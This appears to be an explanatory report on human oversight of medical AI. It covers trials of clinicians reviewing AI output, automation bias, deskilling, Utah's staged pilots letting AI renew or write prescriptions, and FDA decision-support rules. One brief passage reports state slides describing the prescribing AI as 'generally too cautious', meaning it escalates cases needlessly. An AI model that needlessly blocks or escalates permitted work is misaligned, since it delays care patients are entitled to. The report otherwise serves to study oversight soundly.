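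Adding up errors treats them all as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If an AI error that leads to a needless thyroid operation is three times as bad as a wrong override, the 57% threshold falls to 19%. A hospital can make wrong overrides less harmful by having reviewers who doubt a recommendation order another scan or ask a colleague instead of rejecting it. This is another reason to review recommendations before irreversible acts, provided the patient can safely wait.

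### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

Several randomised trials have found that physicians using a language model score no higher than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium*, in a later trial by Goh's group on patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

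Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 101 US physicians wrote management plans for cases based on real questions that generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. The physicians worked with conventional resources, with a newer model, GPT-5.4, or with any tools they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who had it still scored below the best models working alone.

The chat transcripts help explain why. GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physician left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 in those chats. The physicians and the AI therefore made different mistakes, which is when a team should do best, but the physicians did not take full advantage of this. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI per case,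 and some did not use it.

Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. It names algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, as one possible cause. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, and the same clinician can make both. In two thirds of the cases CORA got wrong, Chanda's physicians accepted its answer or made another mistake, and they also did not adopt many of its correct answers.

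Omissions are also hard for reviewers to notice in a written recommendation. Across the systems that Wu and colleagues tested, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm. A physician can see an inappropriate drug in a plan, but has to think of a needed blood test on their own if the plan leaves it out.

These results are evidence against the assumption that a clinician with AI always does better than either alone, but they don't show that AI would be safe without a clinician. The systems Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing in every case would have risked severe harm in 37% of them, so even a flawed tool might help a patient who has no access to a doctor.

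### From written cases to patients

Most of these trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomised studies have tested AI support during a consultation, while the physician is still gathering information. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) acknowledges that studies in which AI beats physicians don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice, but compares them to licensing exams, which also isolate one part of the work.

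The written format probably makes the AI look better than it is, because someone has already gathered the facts and turned the problem into a question with a known answer. A clinician at the bedside can notice that the patient is confused or that the blood sample came from the wrong person, and may reject a recommendation that would look correct in a written case.

The study format may also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be in practice. Physicians in Qazi's study had more than 12 minutes per case, and half of the cases in one group contained errors. A clinician in a busy clinic might see one serious error a month. But real patients come back, test results arrive and colleagues ask questions, so clinicians often have later chances to find a mistake.

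Records from ordinary care show how much clinicians change AI output, but not how many errors they miss. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that software had drafted from recordings of visits. Among 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Writing style and specialty explain some of this range, but the physicians probably didn't all check equally carefully.

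In a British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of general practitioners who used ambient AI said they found errors in 10% to 30% of its documentation. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant. These doctors catch some errors, but the survey can't measure how many they miss.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians may also get worse at catching the AI's errors over time if regular use weakens the skills needed to check it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied how doctors at Polish clinics who regularly used AI to find polyps performed without it. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

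In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the doctors had been exposed to AI and 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and an association remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, it led doctors working without AI to find adenomas in about six fewer patients per 100.

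The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the drop. The patients examined before and after were different people, and they may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Workloads or referral patterns may also have changed. Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People who are used to a program that marks polyps may look less carefully when it is off, and that habit could be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

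A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed doctors prospectively but had some of the same problems. The inexperienced doctors' patients were older and had more symptoms in the third phase than in the first. Some of these doctors also did few procedures in the third phase, so the study could have missed modest lasting effects.

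The evidence that doctors lose skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they follow wrong advice, but even a small loss could matter. In the example with 50 AI errors, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% would raise the total from 48.5 errors to 53.5, so review would add more errors than it removed. Chanda's data suggest how a loss of skill could lower the catch rate. When CORA was wrong, physicians ended up right only if they had answered correctly before seeing its answer, and none of the 44 decisions in which they had also been wrong ended with the right answer.

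### The argument that review is symbolic

In a June 2026 viewpoint in the *Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call review "symbolic reassurance". They argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often turn it into a cursory approval. In many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, they think relying on a reviewer always being available may even increase risk. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) reproduces their summary and some extracts.

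Their other objections would apply even to a reviewer with plenty of time. AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, and a clinician who sees one patient at a time may not notice that a tool fails more often for a particular group. Suppose a program misses a disease in 10% of older women from one minority and in 5% of everyone else. Each missed case looks like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern shows only when someone compares many records. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating the AI's output as one input among others in clinical deliberation, letting communities suspend harmful systems, and making institutions liable.

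Toro-Tobon and colleagues criticize the assumption that clinicians can care for patients and reliably detect errors in complex software at the same time. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price reaches a similar view by examining what each level of oversight can do. A regulator can check a tool once for everybody, and a hospital can check whether it works in its own wards. The rest falls to the provider, who supposedly knows the patient and the setting well enough to use the tool safely. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that providers are poorly prepared for this burden, and that performance standards should allow for variation among providers and their situations.

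The experiments support much of this. Physicians who catch a third of the errors are not a reliable final check, and a regulator who evaluates only the software doesn't know how well it will work with such physicians. But "symbolic" is too strong as a general description, because some reviewers catch most errors, including the lung pathologists and some reviewers of clinical notes. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in.

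The invented splint is only one case, so it is weak evidence. Notes may also be easier to check than diagnoses, since a clinician who has just treated the patient knows whether there was a splint. The objection about unequal errors still stands and is a good reason for hospitals to compare a tool's results across groups of patients, but it doesn't make reviewing individual cases pointless.

### Four conditions for real oversight

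According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions that distinguish real review from symbolic review. They argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene. They want institutions to secure these conditions at every stage, from buying a tool to retiring it, instead of relying on individual vigilance. The conditions are a framework rather than an experimental finding, but the trials help show what each would require.

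Clinicians need more specific **knowledge** than they would get from a general course on AI like the one Qazi's physicians had completed. An endocrinologist needs to know, for example, that a thyroid program often misjudges whether a nodule is solid or cystic. Chanda's results suggest that clinicians also need enough medical knowledge to reach an answer without the program.

**Time** to check drafts is the condition that conflicts most with many hospitals' reason for buying these tools, which is to save time. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, which found that correcting an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply. A hospital that counts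 on saving physicians' time has an incentive not to let them use it for checking.

**Authority** means that a clinician can reject a recommendation without first persuading someone else. Some errors appear only across many patients, so somebody also needs the power to suspend the tool. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to give communities that power.

A clinician's **ability to intervene** depends on the software as well as their position. With version 3.6 of Koios DS, an endocrinologist could notice that a nodule was a cyst and have permission to correct the entry, but the software could still score the nodule as suspicious.

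A sign-off doesn't show whether any of these conditions held. A hospital could find out more by occasionally giving its reviewers old cases with known outcomes, some with correct AI outputs and some with wrong ones. It could then measure how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject, and compare the results with the tool's break-even rate.

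## Handing decisions to the machine in stages

Physicians in Biro's study missed two thirds of the planted errors, which makes their review a weak safeguard. An institution can try to strengthen that review or identify decisions that don't need it. Medicine took the second approach decades ago with a few machines. Utah is now trying it with prescriptions and plans to remove the physician's approval in stages.

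### Machines that already act alone

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm from inside the chest and delivers an electric shock if the lower chambers begin to quiver instead of pumping. A patient in this state loses consciousness within seconds and can die within minutes, so no clinician could approve the shock in time. The device sometimes mistakenly shocks a person whose heartbeat is fast but harmless, which is painful and frightening. Doctors and patients accept these mistakes because a human rescuer would usually arrive too late. Clinicians decide beforehand who gets the device and which rhythms should trigger it, and at check-ups they review the stored record of each shock.

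Autonomy is accepted in automated insulin delivery mainly because most errors are small and correctable. The program makes a new decision every few minutes. If one dose is slightly too large, the sensor shows glucose falling and the program reduces or stops the next dose. But nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, and a large overdose can kill. These systems therefore limit how much the program may give, and they sound an alarm when glucose is low.

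The retinal software that the FDA authorised in 2018 has a narrow task, which is to identify patients who should be referred to an eye specialist. In the 900-patient study that supported the decision, it detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. Missing roughly one in eight patients with this level of disease is tolerable mainly because the disease usually advances slowly and patients should have another photograph a year later. A false alarm leads only to an examination by the specialist.

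Renewing a prescription fits none of these cases neatly. It rarely has to happen within minutes, a wrong renewal can run for 90 days before anyone looks at it, and the drugs range from vitamins to blood thinners. Utah justifies automating renewals mostly as a way to improve access to care, and its main safeguard is to withdraw human review gradually.

### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to sign regulatory mitigation agreements. In these contracts, the state agrees not to enforce named rules against a company during a supervised pilot. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rules must also sign, the first term may not exceed 12 months, and the office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

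Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, got the first agreement for a clinical use. The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. In return for Doctronic's compliance, the state's licensing division does not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice or some of its telehealth rules. It also does not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue.

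A patient who has had their thyroid removed could use the service, because the replacement hormone, levothyroxine, is on the list. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician. Otherwise the patient answers questions about why they take the drug, whether it works, side effects, allergies, other medications, and whether they have had the appropriate blood tests. The program recommends renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines and escalates the case if they don't. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

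What happens to a recommended renewal depends on the phase:

| Phase | Cases covered in the signed contract | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase one uses ordinary human-in-the-loop review. In phase two, a human is on the loop, but the patient may already have the pills when the physician opens the file. In phase three, no physician would review 90% to 95% of renewals, so the system would be autonomous for those patients. A pharmacist still handles each renewal, sees that it came from an AI system, and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

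According to the office's FAQ, the pilot was originally to pass the first gate after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. Accounts of the gate reflect different versions of this rule. The signed contract counts the first 250 patients in total, while Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Moving to phase two still requires the office's approval.

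The change made the gate much stricter. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 reviews come to fewer than one and a half per drug, and common drugs such as statins would probably have accounted for most of them. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has advanced.

The contract is weaker on what counts as passing. In phase one, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, patient satisfaction, and renewal speed. The signed contract sets no threshold for any of these, although the FAQ describes a numeric agreement rate as the usual requirement before oversight becomes lighter. None of the measures is a health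 outcome. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but the contract doesn't require it to contact every patient to check for them.

### The results published in May

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that these were Doctronic's own physicians. The company that wanted to advance therefore employed the people who judged whether its system was ready.

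Expectations were higher before the launch. A state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a similar figure, 99.2% agreement on treatment plans, from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's chief executive helped to write that study. Planning treatment for urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing prescriptions, which may explain much of the gap.

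Based on the May figures, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and the physician would disagree with about 65 of them. If the rate stayed the same in phase two, those 65 would go to the pharmacy before any physician looked at them. In phase three, physicians would never review about 60 of them.

How bad this would be depends on the disagreements. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah slide deck for the licensing board, describes the risk in such cases as generally mild and reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two physicians would also differ on about 9% of renewals, an agreement rate of 91% is roughly the best any system could achieve. The slides also describe the AI as generally too cautious. But an overcautious AI would escalate cases needlessly, so overcaution can't easily explain why physicians objected to renewals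 that the AI had recommended.

An earlier status report, on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, covers about three months of use. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases.

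Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported the May results. The office's FAQ is recent enough to cover pilots that began in October, but it does not mention a move to phase two. The agreement's first term ended that month. According to the FAQ, the agreement does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether to continue it.

### From renewing to prescribing

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in which AI writes the first prescription. As HealthDay (2026) describes it, patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The software then scores the acne from clear to severe, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A clinician's name appears on the prescription, although no clinician wrote it.

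Diagnosing a new patient and choosing a drug is a bigger step than repeating another doctor's choice, so the state limited the pilot to a condition where errors do little damage. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The software may not treat minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or people with severe acne, and it may not prescribe pills. These limits follow a principle stated in the FAQ. The greater the harm from a wrong answer and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to test the use. This is close to the reasoning about irreversible decisions and the value of waiting, since the pilot's stages give the state time to learn.

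HealthDay reports that prescriptions for the first 100 patients are reviewed before release, and those for the next 400 are reviewed weekly after release. Monthly checks then cover at least 10% of prescriptions. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the second stage covers about 500 patients. He may have meant the total for the first two stages, since NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* also reports that sampling begins after 500 prescriptions.

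Nolla's gates are more precisely defined than Doctronic's. In the first stage, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and catch every case its safety rules should block. After a severe adverse event, the company must inform the state within 24 hours and return to full review. NDTV Profit reports that Nolla's own tests showed agreement above 96%.

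Legion Health, a psychiatry company with a refill pilot, must meet a still higher threshold. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the company's first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both companies' thresholds. The comparison is rough because the pilots involve different drugs and may count disagreements differently. Still, it is odd that the pilot with by far the longest drug list started with no published threshold.

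### What a gate of 100 or 250 cases can show

Suppose a pilot passes 250 cases without a serious event. If the true rate of such events is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to gates of the sizes Utah uses. It also shows the chance that a system with a serious event in one case per 1,000 would pass each gate without a serious event.

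| Cases with no serious event | True rate could still be as high as | Events per 10,000 patients at that rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 37% |

These limits may be good enough for acne creams, but a true serious-event rate of 3%, or even 0.3%, would be alarming for blood thinners. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a pilot would need about 30,000 cases without a serious event.

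The figures are worse when different drugs are counted together. If blood thinners accounted for ten of Doctronic's first 250 renewals, having no serious events among those ten would still be compatible with a serious-event rate of about 26% for those drugs. The switch to counting by medication group mostly fixes this, though a group's total could still obscure the risk of a dangerous drug that patients rarely take.

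In phase one, the physician can block a bad renewal before the patient gets it, so a phase without injuries shows that the AI and the physician are safe together but is weak evidence that the AI is safe alone. The AI's errors appear only as disagreements with the physician. Phase two provides the first direct evidence of what happens without prior approval, and that evidence comes from the patients who bear the risk. Even then, reviewers can read a file within days, but a patient on a 90-day renewal might have a bleed in the third month, after the pilot has advanced.

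Small gates detect common faults better than rare ones. A gate that requires agreement in at least 95 of 100 cases will also pass some weak systems and fail some adequate ones. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance. A system with a true rate of 96%, the rate Nolla believes its own system has, would fail about one time in five.

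Sampling in the last phase also finds common faults more easily than rare ones, as with Grow Therapy's coach. If reviewers read 5% of renewals, they would see on average one in every 20 faulty renewals. The other 19 would be caught only if a pharmacist or patient noticed a problem.

### Agreement and good outcomes

Nearly all the published thresholds concern agreement with physicians, which is quick to measure but can mislead in both directions. Suppose the thyroid patient who asks to renew levothyroxine feels well, but the dose has become too high, which over years can weaken bones and disturb the heart's rhythm. Only a blood test would show this. If the reviewing physician sees the same interview and pharmacy record as the AI, both will probably approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement even though the dose is wrong.

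The reviewer's habits also affect the score. Some of the 91% may reflect automation bias, because Doctronic's physicians judged renewals that the AI had already recommended. But a physician who refuses a renewal may be more cautious than the patient's condition requires, and a patient who then runs out of a blood pressure drug is worse off.

A stronger test would compare what happens to patients. The state could randomly assign people who request a renewal to the AI or to ordinary care, then count hospital visits, lapses in treatment and overdue blood tests in both groups. This trial would need many more patients than the early phases include. Without such a comparison, a pilot could show that the AI closely matches physicians' decisions, but not whether either renews prescriptions well.

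### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by eleven members, to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a refill is not a routine administrative task, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

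The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two state directors replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals, but reminded it that its role was advisory.

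The physician's review is a persuasive reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's main objection, which applies to the phases in which that review comes late or not at all. The board's complaint about consultation was also fair and had some effect. The board has since formed a working group that discusses proposals with the office. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of its prescriptions.

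### What human prescribers see

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, addresses the clinical objection from critics, who had pointed out that Doctronic works without the patient's full health record. That record might show a failing kidney, a new pregnancy or a recent decision to stop the drug, whereas Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed.

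The office replied that many human prescribers don't use a full record either. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a full record from Doctronic would hold it to a standard that these channels don't meet.

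This is a good reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor, as the board's letter did when it described what each refill requires, which many refills don't get. But the office also conceded that the comparison is incomplete. Emergency doctors can examine patients, and pharmacists can talk to them face to face. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system can't. The memo also acknowledges that past records are most informative in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers, and that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited.

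The office considered requiring a record or a free video visit, recommending one, or changing nothing. It chose to recommend one and have Doctronic note why patients decline. It reasoned in part that the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine, or with the memo, which names thyroid tests among the useful contents of a full record. The memo also proposes blood tests before renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and some blood thinners.

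The memo's proposals for the riskiest drugs are more convincing. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These patients would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a headache drug.

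### Access

The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can process a renewal in minutes, day or night. For someone about to run out of a blood thinner, delay can itself cause irreversible harm. Dinsmore says a renewal costs $4.

The office also cites an estimate linking 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, because people also stop taking drugs for reasons such as cost, side effects or forgetfulness. The pilot hasn't yet been shown to reach people who would otherwise go without medication. It may mostly attract patients who have a doctor and find the app more convenient.

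Those patients could miss check-ups. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that physicians use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems. The contract preserves some of these visits by limiting the number of refills before the patient must see a clinician in person or by video. Tight limits protect the check-ups but make renewals less convenient, so the balance depends on where Utah sets them for each drug.

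### The medical associations and the FDA

The American Medical Association's position in 2026 is that AI may assist physicians but shouldn't practise medicine on its own. In January its chief executive, John Whyte, warned in a statement quoted by Axios that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Speaking about Nolla in October, he said that AI tools that practise medicine should be held to very high standards, "just as humans are", and that he didn't think they could meet that burden. The association's wider policy also leaves the weighing of risks to physicians.

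The comparison with humans is less favourable to physicians than Whyte implies. A covering doctor who approves a queue of refills doesn't have to show 95% agreement with anyone, but has spent years in supervised training and can lose a licence. The state's slides list a similar path for software among possible long-term models, in which the FDA evaluates the software's training and the state then monitors a "digital residency".

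The American College of Physicians represents specialists in internal medicine. Writing for the college, Carney and Tipton urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, with physician oversight and reporting of adverse events. A pilot could in principle supply that evidence. Better data would not answer the objection of the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which argues that software should not refill prescriptions autonomously at all because it is not a licensed professional.

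There was no independent evidence at the start. The March *JAMA Health Forum* article criticised the thin pre-launch evidence and the lack of plans for independent evaluation or publication. The state has since published results and begun a third-party evaluation, and it promises in its FAQ that new proposals will get outside clinical and technical vetting. About 40 proposals were waiting when it prepared the slides. A company shouldn't enter phase two on the strength of its own employees' reviews, and Utah can use the outside evaluation to avoid that.

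Utah can set aside only its own rules. The contract makes Doctronic responsible for any federal permissions it needs, and the office says in its FAQ that the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software. That is the state's view of federal law, not an FDA finding that the system is safe to act alone. The makers of the retinal software had to obtain such a finding before any clinic could use it. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would expressly allow AI to prescribe FDA-approved drugs within federal limits. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that the bill would still require state law to authorise the technology, so a state that takes the opposite course to Utah, as California has, could keep such systems out.

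## What American law requires of the clinician and the software

Utah could set aside its own licensing rules for Doctronic but not the federal law on medical devices. Under that law, the need for FDA review before clinics use a program depends partly on who receives its advice. A program may need no federal review if it advises a clinician who can check the reasoning behind the advice, but a program that gives the same advice to a patient is a medical device. State laws add duties for clinics and insurers.

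### Four criteria for staying outside FDA review

US law defines a medical device broadly enough to include software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of that definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

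1. **Data.** The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendation.** It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
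4. **Independent review.** It is meant to let that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Whether a number counts as medical information or as a pattern depends largely on how often a device measures it. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. The FDA also treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, but generally not vital signs from separate clinic visits.

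Nurses, pharmacists, psychologists and licensed technologists count as health care professionals, as doctors do. The exemption requires that a professional receive the software's recommendation, so software that advises patients or their families doesn't qualify. On the same reading, a program that renewed prescriptions without sending its recommendation to a clinician wouldn't qualify either.

A developer that thinks its product meets the four criteria can sell it without applying to the FDA, though the agency may later disagree. The guidance is not binding, and a court could read the statute differently. The government can also end the exemption for a type of software, after notice and public comment, if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

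### What a clinician needs in order to review

The independent review criterion is the one that relies on a human in the loop. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should also list the data the software needs and describe in plain language how it works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected.

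One of the FDA's examples is a program for end-stage kidney disease that compares a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details with practice guidelines, then lists treatment options. It passes because the clinician can see which guidelines it applied, how the patient matched the criteria for each option, and whether any expected data were missing. The clinician also has the time and training to read the guidelines.

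Another program, which lists follow-up options after a mammogram, is a device because the clinician can't tell whether its results apply to the patient. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the clinician is in no hurry. But the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the program uses or whether the training and test data were independent, and the program doesn't show which variables influenced its recommendation.

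In the kidney example, the FDA does not check the program's accuracy before sale, because Congress assumed that a clinician who can see the reasoning will catch a bad recommendation. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a product can meet it even if busy clinicians rarely look at the explanation. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the output as intended.

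Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA, the dermatology program that cites its sources, suggests that showing the basis for a recommendation can both help and mislead physicians. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right usually kept their answer if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but usually gave it up if they thought one did. A developer could therefore satisfy the independent review criterion with an explanation that makes some of the software's errors more convincing. A test with planted errors would show how often this happens, but the FDA does not require one for the exemption.

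### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The statute did not change, so the two versions differ in how the agency reads it and when it plans to act.

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
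| Risk scores | Fail the recommendation criterion | The FDA deleted this statement and now lists some risk scores among the products it will leave alone |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail both the recommendation and independent review criteria | Fail independent review; the FDA's examples still cite both criteria |
| Automation bias | Explained mainly under recommendation | Explained under independent review |
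| Account of how the software works | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, with detail suited to the user |

Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion for non-device status, but the FDA is choosing not to regulate it, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. This is enforcement discretion, which means that the FDA does not intend to enforce requirements that legally apply. The agency can therefore reverse that decision without waiting for Congress. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, goes further than the guidance when it states that such software can now count as a non-device.

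The condition that only one option be clinically appropriate is awkward, because clinicians often have to judge whether it is met. The FDA's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program picks the wrong drug, another option was appropriate. The developer has to estimate beforehand how often that will happen, and the FDA will not ordinarily check the estimate.

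The FDA will leave alone a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data whose relevance is not established, remains a device on which the agency will focus its oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't say where it draws the line between 24 hours and the indefinite future. They also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers haven't validated them properly. Outside researchers found the first version of Epic's sepsis model much less accurate than the company had reported, which gives some reason for that worry.

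Law firms disagree about how the FDA now treats time-critical decisions and automation bias. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) says the FDA removed its discussion of both and so widened the range of software for clinicians that doesn't count as a device. Cooley says the FDA moved automation bias to the independent review criterion and now considers time-critical use under both that criterion and the recommendation criterion.

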